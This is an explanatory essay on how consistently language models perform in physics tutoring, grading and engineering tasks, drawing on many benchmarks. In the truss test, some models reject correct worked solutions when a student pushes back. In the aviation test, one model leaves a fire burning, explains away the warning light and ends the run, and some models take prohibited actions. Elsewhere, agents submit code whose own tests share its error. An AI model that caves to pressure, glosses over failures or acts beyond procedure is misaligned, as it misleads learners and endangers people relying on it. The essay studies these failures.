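A model's error rate can change sharply with the difficulty of the problem. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave five models 13 simple and nine advanced problems in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. They ran each problem three times in late 2024. Experts marked the answers like a student's exam, with half a point for each correct step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o earned 87% to 89% of the points on the simple problems. On the advanced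 ones, the four models that could attempt them averaged between 41% and 55%, and none solved any advanced problem in all three runs.

Loubet and colleagues conclude that some of the ranking may be due to chance, because the models' averages differed by less than the standard deviation of the repeated runs, which was 20 to 24 percentage points on the advanced problems. But that standard deviation seems to include differences between problems as well as variation between repeats, and an average over 27 runs varies much less than a single run. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good. The individual scores are better evidence of inconsistency, because none of the five models produced the same results each time.

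All five models failed one of the simple problems, in which a gas expands without exchanging heat and the student has to find the work and the change in entropy. The problem statement doesn't describe the process as reversible, and the given pressures and volumes show that it isn't. Every model treated it as reversible in all three runs, which would make the entropy change zero instead of 15.4 J/(kg K). The researchers then tried o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 points out of 4.5. This more capable model no longer failed consistently, but a student who asked it once could have received a perfect solution or a nearly worthless one.

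A few months later, the same group gave o3, a newer reasoning model, a real university exam (*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025). Of the 90 students who took the exam, 58% failed and one earned an A. o3 scored above 90% in each of three runs, higher than every student, and its results hardly differed between runs. Its only major mistake concerned the thermal properties of liquids with constant density. But the exam had only three problems, and the analysis counted for more than the final number, so a score above 90% doesn't mean 90% of the answers were right.

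The same model did less well on a stricter test. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) introduced UTQA, a set of 50 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics. The wrong options reflect common misconceptions, and there is no partial credit. The best of 19 models was again o3, with 82%. The models averaged 67% on the 33 text questions and only 32% on the 17 questions with diagrams, where guessing would score 25%. The models could usually read the axes and the shape of a curve, but often failed to connect them with the physics, such as the rule that the area under a pressure–volume curve gives the work.

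Geißler and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4o's score on the text questions varied between repeated runs. The standard deviation was about five percentage points, or 1.65 of the 33 questions. By the formula for totals given earlier, two runs would disagree on at least five questions.

Unclear wording did more harm, lowering GPT-4o's average from 52% to 40% when the researchers rewrote the questions less clearly but kept the physics the same. Moderate spelling mistakes made no difference. Students who are still learning a subject's vocabulary are likely to ask unclear questions, so a benchmark with carefully edited wording may overestimate how well a tutor will answer them.

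### Where does the 95% threshold come from?

Geißler and colleagues set 95% accuracy as the minimum for unsupervised tutoring, and no model from 2025 reached it. They call the threshold provisional. They support it only by citing VanLehn's 2011 review of how effective human and computer tutors are, and they don't explain how 95% follows from it.

Under the threshold formula in the previous section, 95% is the right minimum if a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. No experiment described here measures that ratio. The statistics experiment comes closest, since it shows how far errors lowered practice scores. But it compared the faulty chatbot with an error-free one, so it doesn't show how much the right answers helped. The ratio probably varies with the type of error. An arithmetic slip in one exercise may waste a few minutes of a student's time, whereas a false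 idea about entropy can cause mistakes in every later problem that depends on it.

The number can still be useful as a convention. A student who asks 100 questions during a course would get, on average, 18 wrong answers from a tutor that is right 82% of the time and five from one that is right 95% of the time. If the student notices 15% of the wrong answers, about 15 of the 18 and four of the five go unnoticed. Even at 95%, a student who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

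UTQA's 50 questions are also too few to show that a model meets the 95% threshold, though they can show that a model falls short. The 95% confidence interval for o3's score of 41 out of 50 is 69% to 90%, which is entirely below the threshold. But even a perfect score would give an interval of 93% to 100%, which includes values below 95%.

Geißler and colleagues add that accuracy is necessary but not enough, because a tutor also has to give timely feedback and clear up misunderstandings in conversation. Their questions don't test these two skills.

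### Solving a problem and defending a right answer

*TrussTutor-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests some of these other abilities on much newer models. A truss is a framework of straight bars joined at their ends, as in many bridges and roofs. Students learn to calculate how strongly a load stretches or compresses each bar. Diagrams had also been a weakness in statics. In a small test reported in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026), ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 statics problems presented as text, but only 17 when they came as diagrams and 15 when the numbers in the diagrams had also changed. The perfect score on text is less impressive because ChatGPT had generated the problems itself.

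Apostolakis and colleagues collected 200 truss problems, 98 from textbooks and 102 of their own, each with a drawing. They solved every problem with two independent methods, and a person checked the result. Each of thirteen models then attempted every problem once, and an attempt counted as correct only if every requested quantity was right. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems.

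In a second test, a simulated student showed the model a correct worked solution and insisted that it was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. The table shows nine of the 13 models, with Wilson intervals for the share of problems solved.

| Model | Problems solved | 95% interval | Correct work confirmed despite the student's doubt |
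|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 94% to 99% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 92% to 98% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 91% to 97% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89% to 96% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 87% to 95% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 87% to 95% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 81% to 90% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 68% to 80% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 58% to 71% | 76.0% |

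A model's ability to solve problems was a poor predictor of whether it would accept a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more problems than Gemini 4 Argon but rejected 22% of the correct solutions, while Argon rejected 1.5%. Some of these rejections could mean that the model didn't understand the problem, so Apostolakis and colleagues also calculated rejection rates for only the problems that each model had solved itself. On those, the share of correct solutions rejected ranged from 1.6% for Argon to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. It was 12.4% overall for the ten commercial models and 34.6% for the three openly available ones.

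The test is harsh, because when a professor and an answer key both disagree with a student, the student has usually made a mistake, and a human tutor would start by looking for it. The test also had no comparison in which the student asked neutrally whether the correct work was right, so the rejection rates combine a tendency to give in to the professor and answer key with any tendency to find fault in correct work. Either tendency harms the student in the same way, by sending them to look for an error that doesn't exist.

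In a third test, the worked solution contained one error, and the student asked only whether it was correct. The models identified the error and the step where it occurred in 90.4% to 100% of cases. These scores may overstate their ability, because one of the two kinds of error was always in step 1 and the other was almost always in step 2. A model that declared step 1 wrong every time would have scored 100% on the first kind. GLM-5.3-Flash, which rejected more than half of the correct solutions, scored 92.6% on that kind. The solutions were also neatly typeset in numbered steps. Apostolakis and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit for real student work, which is often handwritten and may contain several mistakes.

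GPT-6 Astra did best at solving the problems, with 194 of 200 correct, but its interval of 94% to 99% includes the 95% threshold. A model would have needed at least 197 correct answers for its whole interval to lie above 95%. The interval also depends on the 200 problems being a random sample of the problems that students bring, which is only roughly true because they came from six textbooks and one research group.

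The researchers ran each task only once because the whole test cost about $2,000, so the result also doesn't show how repeatable Astra's answers are on a single problem. Astra might resemble either Steady or Variable, the two imaginary models described earlier. A student stuck on one of the six unsolved problems would gain nothing by asking again if Astra is like Steady. If it is like Variable, a second attempt would usually give the right answer, but the student would still have to know which of the two answers to believe. The same uncertainty applies to the rejected solutions.

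Comparisons between models also require some caution because the models ran with different settings for how long they reasoned. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer problems than Claude Opus 5 despite a higher setting, and the researchers can't tell whether the model or the setting was responsible.

### Does the same exam get the same grade twice?

A model that is inconsistent between runs may mislead a student it tutors or give two students different marks for the same work. The most direct test of grading consistency is to have the model grade the same papers again. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten computer graphics exams twice, a week apart, with the same marking scheme. The two totals for each exam differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average, and by 2 at most. The intraclass correlation, which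 is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers, was 0.96.

Agreement between the two gradings depended on the type of question. The marks matched for 72 of 75 multiple-choice answers and 46 of 60 short written answers, but for only 5 of 15 drawings.

No student's grade changed between the two gradings, but with only 15 papers, the true rate of such changes could be as high as 18%. Even with a correlation of 0.96, each total has a standard deviation of about 0.75 marks around the average of many gradings. A student whose average is half a mark above a grade boundary would fall below it in about one grading in four. Averaging four gradings would reduce this chance to about one in 11.

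Averaging can't correct a grader that is too generous or too strict. Claude's first grading averaged 1.18 marks higher than AlGhamdi's on these 15 papers and 0.68 higher on 20 other papers. A constant difference does little harm if the same grader marks everyone. In this course, however, AlGhamdi marked 16 papers by hand because those students had not agreed to AI grading. They would be at a disadvantage unless the later review of the AI's grades removed the difference.

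Grading an essay repeatedly makes its score more stable but not more accurate, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Two models agreed equally well with human graders about which essays were better, but their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Upgrading one model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so students graded before and after an update may face different standards. The study recommends regrading a fixed set of essays at regular intervals to detect such shifts. A check with 20 essays detected four of five.

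A model's settings can also make its grading consistent. AlGhamdi cites a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded each answer five times. Agreement between its grades was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The most consistent models in the study were not the ones that agreed most with human graders.

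Small differences can become large ones when a system converts marks into bands. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI that examines programming students orally and then grades the transcript. One part of the system was almost perfectly repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.999. But in six sittings, repeated gradings of the same transcript gave scores 6 to 12 points apart, because a half-point change on a single answer could move the average into another band. Even perfectly repeatable grading would not remove variation between the exams themselves. Scores from two oral exams of the same student correlated at just 0.31, partly because the exams covered different pieces of work, and it isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the rest was error.

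Human graders also disagree with one another. Loubet and colleagues estimated that experienced markers typically differed by about half a point on the same thermodynamics answer. But a course may protect students from markers' errors through second marking and the right to appeal.

AlGhamdi kept both of these protections. An instructor reviewed every AI grade before it counted, and students received their scanned exams and could have them regraded by hand without giving a reason. The system flagged 76.7% of the papers, mainly because they were close to a grade boundary, so reviewing only the flagged papers would have avoided less than a quarter of the reviews. AlGhamdi considers the system ready to help grade multiple-choice and short answers, but not to replace the instructor for drawings or for students near a boundary.

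### What does a verified solution change?

A teacher who sets exercises usually has the solutions and can give them to the tutoring system. The model can then compare the student's work with a correct solution instead of solving the problem itself. This is a different task, and the model probably succeeds at it more often.

Apostolakis and colleagues describe two trials of tutors that worked this way. In the first, nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did better during practice but scored 17% lower on a later exam without help. A version that had verified solutions and gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. But *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) points out that students who used this version learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. In the second trial, a tutor designed around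 active learning roughly doubled learning gains in a university physics course.

Both tutors combined verified solutions with a particular way of teaching, so the trials can't show how much each contributed. The first trial also shows that even correct answers can harm learning, because students who simply ask for solutions miss the practice they need.

Verified solutions cover only the prepared exercises, not students' follow-up questions, and they don't guarantee that the model explains the solution correctly. They may also cause a new kind of error. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of classroom chatbots, gives the example of a bot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. It is also unclear whether a verified solution would stop a model from giving in to a doubtful student. The models in the truss test had no reference solution, and they rejected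 correct work even when they had solved the same problem in a separate run.

On typeset, two-dimensional truss problems, the best current models reach the 95% mark even without such help. Gemini 4 Argon scored at least 95% at solving problems, confirming correct work and finding both kinds of planted error, and GPT-6 Astra did so on at least three of these four measures. The case for letting students use these models unsupervised is strongest for exercises like these, especially with verified solutions and after students have learned the basics. Li recommends the same timing, because students who already know something about a topic are more likely to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

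## Are language models reliable enough for engineering work without review?

Engineers can usually spot a model's mistakes more easily than students can, because they know the subject and have established ways to check a result. But a mistake they miss can end up in a bridge or an aircraft. Several groups have measured how consistently models do engineering tasks by running each task three or five times.

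### Code for simulating structures

Much of structural engineering relies on the finite element method. A program divides an object into many small pieces, describes how each piece deforms under load, and combines the descriptions into one system of equations. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) had models write parts of such programs, at the level of a first graduate course. The models got a detailed description of each part but couldn't run their code. A run succeeded only if the code's output matched that of a correct program on every test input. Three models from late 2025 attempted each of the 33 tasks five times.

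| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Tasks with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 29 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 28 | 19 | 9 |

Claude had a slightly higher average than GPT-5, but there were three fewer tasks that it solved in every run. All three models failed the same three tasks in every run. Those tasks required a formula for how the forces already in a structure change its stiffness, which textbooks present inconsistently. A task's difficulty for a person did not always predict whether a model would solve it. GPT-5 failed all five attempts to divide a bar into equal elements, one of the simplest tasks, but completed a full analysis of a loaded bar every time. The benchmark rejects code that imports an unlisted library, so GPT-5's mistake may not have been mathematical.

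In November 2026, three members of the team published results for newer models on 17 harder tasks, involving problems such as metals that deform permanently and structures that vibrate. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models, running each five times per task. When the models could not run their code, the best one succeeded 87.1% of the time. Letting a model run and revise its code often but not always helped. For Claude Opus 5, it raised the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds from 90.6% to 96.5%, and the chance that all three succeed from 65.9% to 77.1%.

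These agents could test their own work, but they still submitted wrong code. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 such submissions, using language models as judges and a set of categories developed partly by hand. In 73.1% of them the agent's tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. For example, an agent can use the same wrong formula in its code and its test, and the test then passes.

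Using one agent to write the code and another to test it gave the best result, raising the chance of three successes in three runs to 88.8%, compared with 77.1% for Claude. That gain amounts to about two of the 17 tasks, and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory. A separate tester may also help because writing code and testing it are different skills. Without running any code, the model that most often wrote correct programs scored only 49.9% at writing tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones, while the best tester scored 82.6%.

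### One run of a buckling calculation

In one FEM-Bench task, the model has to complete code that calculates how much load a frame of slender columns and beams can carry before it buckles (a member suddenly bows sideways). The model is given code for the difficult stiffness formula and has to write the rest of the analysis. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in four of five runs, and GPT-5 succeeded in two. Four successes in five runs are consistent with a success probability between 38% and 96%.

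The engineer runs the model once, and the resulting program calculates that the frame can carry three times its design load. If p is 80%, up to one in five such programs is wrong. Some faulty programs crash, which reveals the problem, but others produce a plausible number.

Asking the model for tests would not have helped much. None of the ten models in the original FEM-Bench wrote a test for this task that accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones.

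A better check is to run the program on a case with a known answer. A straight column with hinged ends buckles at the load

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. A program that gets this case wrong is faulty, but a program that gets it right may still have a fault.

For example, one of the deliberately faulty programs in FEM-Bench swaps a beam's resistance to bending in its two sideways directions. Suppose a column can bend freely both ways but resists bending four times as much in one direction as in the other. It buckles in the weaker direction. The faulty program predicts the wrong direction but the right load, so it passes the check.

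Now suppose a brace at mid-height stops the column from bending in its stiffer direction. The column can still bend in its weaker direction, so the true buckling load stays the same. The faulty program gives the weaker direction four times its real resistance and so reports four times the true load. The engineer's safety factor of three is then actually only 0.75, and the column would buckle before it reached its design load. A second test case that included a brace would have exposed the fault.

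### Layouts that pass the checker but not the expert

The automatic checker in *2D-FET-Bench* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) missed many faults in the transistor layouts that agents drew. Researchers make some experimental transistors from flakes of material only a few atoms thick. Each flake has a different outline, so an engineer usually draws the electrical contacts for each one by hand. The benchmark gave agents the coordinates of the flakes and a written specification, then used a program to check the widths, spacing and crossings in the finished layout.

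GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved the fewest truss problems of the 13 models described earlier, did best of the six models here, succeeding in 62.3% of its attempts. Of the 128 tasks, it solved 103 (80.5%) at least once in five attempts and 56 (43.8%) every time. It did much worse on larger tasks, succeeding in all 145 attempts at layouts with one transistor but in only 11 of 100 attempts at layouts with ten or more. An engineer could therefore tell in advance which tasks the model was likely to fail. Some failures were also easy to spot afterward, because the agent declared the task impossible in 63 of its 241 failed attempts.

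But an expert in making such devices looked at one passing layout from each of the 103 tasks and judged only 62 usable. If the same share applies to all of Luna's passing layouts, only about 38% of its attempts produced a usable one. The checker would then have accepted about 40% of the unusable layouts, even if every layout it rejected was unusable. Retrying until the checker accepts a layout is therefore of limited use.

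The expert's verdicts also affect how much time the agent saves. Zhou and colleagues estimate that drawing all 128 layouts by hand would take about 20 hours, while Luna needed 1.6 hours with eight tasks running at once. They call this roughly ten times faster if the layouts are as good as manual ones. If only 48 of the 128 are usable, an engineer still has to draw 80 by hand, which takes 12.5 hours. That leaves 7.5 of the 20 hours to review the 80 or so layouts that passed the checker, so the agent saves no time if the review takes more than about six minutes per layout.

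### Emergency steps done in one run and left out in the next

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in simulated emergencies on two light aircraft. A captain flew the aircraft while the model read the instruments and operated the switches. A run succeeded only if the model completed the manufacturer's procedure without taking a prohibited action. Each model attempted 73 tasks three times. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%).

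In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro faced a simulated electrical fire. It cut the main power and used the extinguisher but left the standby battery on, so the fire continued. The model checked the warning display several times and suggested that the light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the run with the fire warning still showing.

Of the steps that models left out in one run, they performed 44% to 89% in another run of the same task, depending on the model. In these cases the model could produce the right action but didn't do so reliably.

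Other mistakes were systematic. For an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook tells the pilot to open the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. In some runs, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers studied closed it to starve the fire of air. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on 20 tasks from procedures where several models gave the same mistaken reason, and 80% of the time on 20 other tasks. Rerunning the model is unlikely to correct an error that comes from a plausible general rule.

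A more consistent model can be less safe. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs. Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks, compared with 42% for Gemini, but it took a prohibited action in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.5% for Gemini.

The models had to recall the procedures without a handbook or checklist, both of which pilots have. A checklist would probably prevent many of the omissions, but the experiment didn't test this.

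Planning work can be even less repeatable. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as routing trucks or scheduling staff. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent software solved 35.5% of the 107 tasks in a single run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks at least once, but only one of them all three times.

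Apart from the November study of simulation code, these tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the success rates probably understate what the best models can now do.

### What failure rates do safety standards allow?

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and industrial processes. It defines four safety integrity levels. For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, like a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, the standard limits the probability that the system fails when needed. For systems that act more often or continuously, it limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

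| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

For large passenger aircraft, US and European regulators expect a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure can cause such a catastrophe. For light single-engine aircraft, US guidance allows about one catastrophic failure in a million hours.

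A benchmark failure rate of 20% is many millions of times higher than these numbers, but the two can't be compared directly. A benchmark counts failures per attempted task, and many of those failures would be harmless or easy to notice. The standards limit dangerous failures of a finished system, after designers have reviewed and tested it and added backups.

The hourly figures also apply mainly to parts that wear out or break at random. A design error, by contrast, is present in every copy from the start. If a model writes a faulty buckling program, chance plays a role only when the model writes the code. The program then gives the same wrong answer every time someone enters the same frame. For this reason, the standards mostly require careful methods of developing and checking software instead of a measured failure rate for the code.

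The emergency tasks come closest to measuring a failure rate per demand, since the model has to act correctly when something goes wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 27% of runs, while even the lowest safety integrity level allows at most 10%. Even this comparison is loose, because the 73 tasks are not a representative sample of real emergencies and the failures were not necessarily all dangerous. Sol took a prohibited action in only 2.7% of runs, although leaving out a step can also be dangerous.

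Repeated runs also can't establish the stricter levels in practice. By the approximation given earlier, showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

### When does a tool need proof that it works?

The evidence that safety standards require for a tool depends on what happens to its output, and not every tool has to be free of errors. Developers of aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C. Its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. A tool needs qualification if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. This includes tools that take over verification, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework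 in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) points out, and the work of qualifying them can cancel out the benefit of automation.

A language model that drafts flight software needs no qualification if the team reviews and tests all of the software as usual, but it does need qualification if it also writes the tests and the team stops writing its own. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software.

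ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, applies the same principle with two questions.

| Could a tool error cause or hide a safety fault? | Would someone prevent or detect the error? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | Not needed |
| Yes | Very likely | Not needed |
| Yes | Fairly likely | Needed |
| Yes | Unlikely or unknown | Needed, usually with stricter methods |

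A language model that produces unchecked code for a car's brakes would belong in the bottom row. Qualifying it would be difficult, partly because qualification applies to one version of a tool in one setting. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a team reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, requirements and operating environment stay the same. A model that its provider can update without notice doesn't meet this condition. A company could run a fixed copy of an openly available model, but it would still have to show that the copy does the job reliably.

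### Who answers for the result?

In the United States, a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for most buildings, bridges and other public works, and is professionally responsible for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics allows engineers to sign only work within their competence that they have directed and controlled.

The society's ethics board applied this rule to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer used AI-assisted software to produce design documents for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found mismatched dimensions and missing safety features. The board faulted the engineer for failing to keep proper control of the work, though it did not consider the use of AI unethical in itself.

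A model's success rate therefore can't replace the engineer's judgement of the particular design. The rule doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. Engineers already sign designs based on simulation software whose calculations they couldn't repeat by hand. They check what goes into the program and test whether the results make sense. The same approach can work for a language model if the available checks are good enough.

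### How much can ordinary engineering checks catch?

Engineers have always made mistakes, and the case for using models rests on the checks that already exist to catch them. A model can make more mistakes than an engineer and still leave fewer undetected if its work is checked more strictly.

Some checks can be strict and quick, because a correct answer has to obey the laws of physics. The forces on a structure at rest must balance, and a symmetrical structure under a symmetrical load must deform symmetrically. In a finite element calculation, the result should also approach a fixed value as the elements get smaller.

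An older example shows why the engineer's choice of check matters. Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about a six-metre beam. The beam had one support, A, two metres from the left end and another, B, at the right end. A load of 40 kilonewtons (kN) was spread evenly over the two metres to the left of A.

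| | Upward force at A | Upward force at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 kN | 30 kN | 40 kN |
| o1-preview | 30 kN | 10 kN | 40 kN |
| Correct answer | 50 kN | −10 kN | 40 kN |

The forces in both wrong answers add up to the right total, so checking the vertical forces would not reveal the error, but checking the turning effects around A would. The load acts on average one metre to the left of A, so it tends to lift the right end. An upward force at B, four metres to the right of A, would lift it further. Only a downward force of 10 kN at B balances the load, since 10 × 4 = 40 × 1. An engineer who relied on either model might rest the beam on a simple bearing at B, where it needs an anchor to hold it down.

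Safety factors would not help in this case. They allow for uncertain loads, variations in materials and small errors in calculation. A safety factor of two can compensate for a 20% error in a buckling load, but not for a fourfold error or an anchor missing from the design.

A separate program can check a language model's work automatically. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model design beams, trusses and frames. A finite element program calculated how each design would behave and compared the results with building code limits. If a design broke a limit, the system sent the model details of which limit it broke and by how much, for up to ten rounds of repair. In 44 test cases, the share of designs that met the code rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. The researchers found no detectable difference between the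 two language models they tried, and they attribute the improvement to the checking program.

This supports the view that a good external check can matter more than a better model. But the 98.6% covers only what the program checks. If the model mistakes a beam's span for its total length, the program may approve a result that is correct for the wrong beam. Luo and colleagues guard against this by showing the user a drawing of the structure, its supports and its loads before the calculation starts, but the user still has to notice the mistake.

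### Which work has no cheap check?

An engineer's decisions about what to calculate are the hardest to check. They include which loads a building must withstand, how firmly the ground is assumed to hold its foundations, and which accidents to plan for. If those assumptions are wrong, a second solver that uses them will give the same wrong answer as the first. In ORAgentBench, 54.8% of failures began at a similar stage, when agents missed a rule of the operation or translated it wrongly into mathematics.

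Written requirements are also hard to check. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote parts of the documents that define what a complex system has to do. When the models were prompted carefully, a text-comparison program could not tell their text from an expert's. A closer reading found numbers with no supporting evidence, unnecessary detail, and requirements fixed before anyone had enough information to set them. No calculation would have revealed these faults, because an expert had to judge whether each requirement made sense for the system. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

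The same applies to a complete design. *StructureClaw* (2026) tests agents on 50 structural engineering scenarios. An agent passes by meeting a list of specified conditions, which doesn't establish that its design is suitable for construction or professional approval.

An available check may take too long in an emergency. An engineer can take an afternoon to test a buckling program against known cases, but a captain dealing with an electrical fire has only moments to compare the copilot's actions with the checklist.
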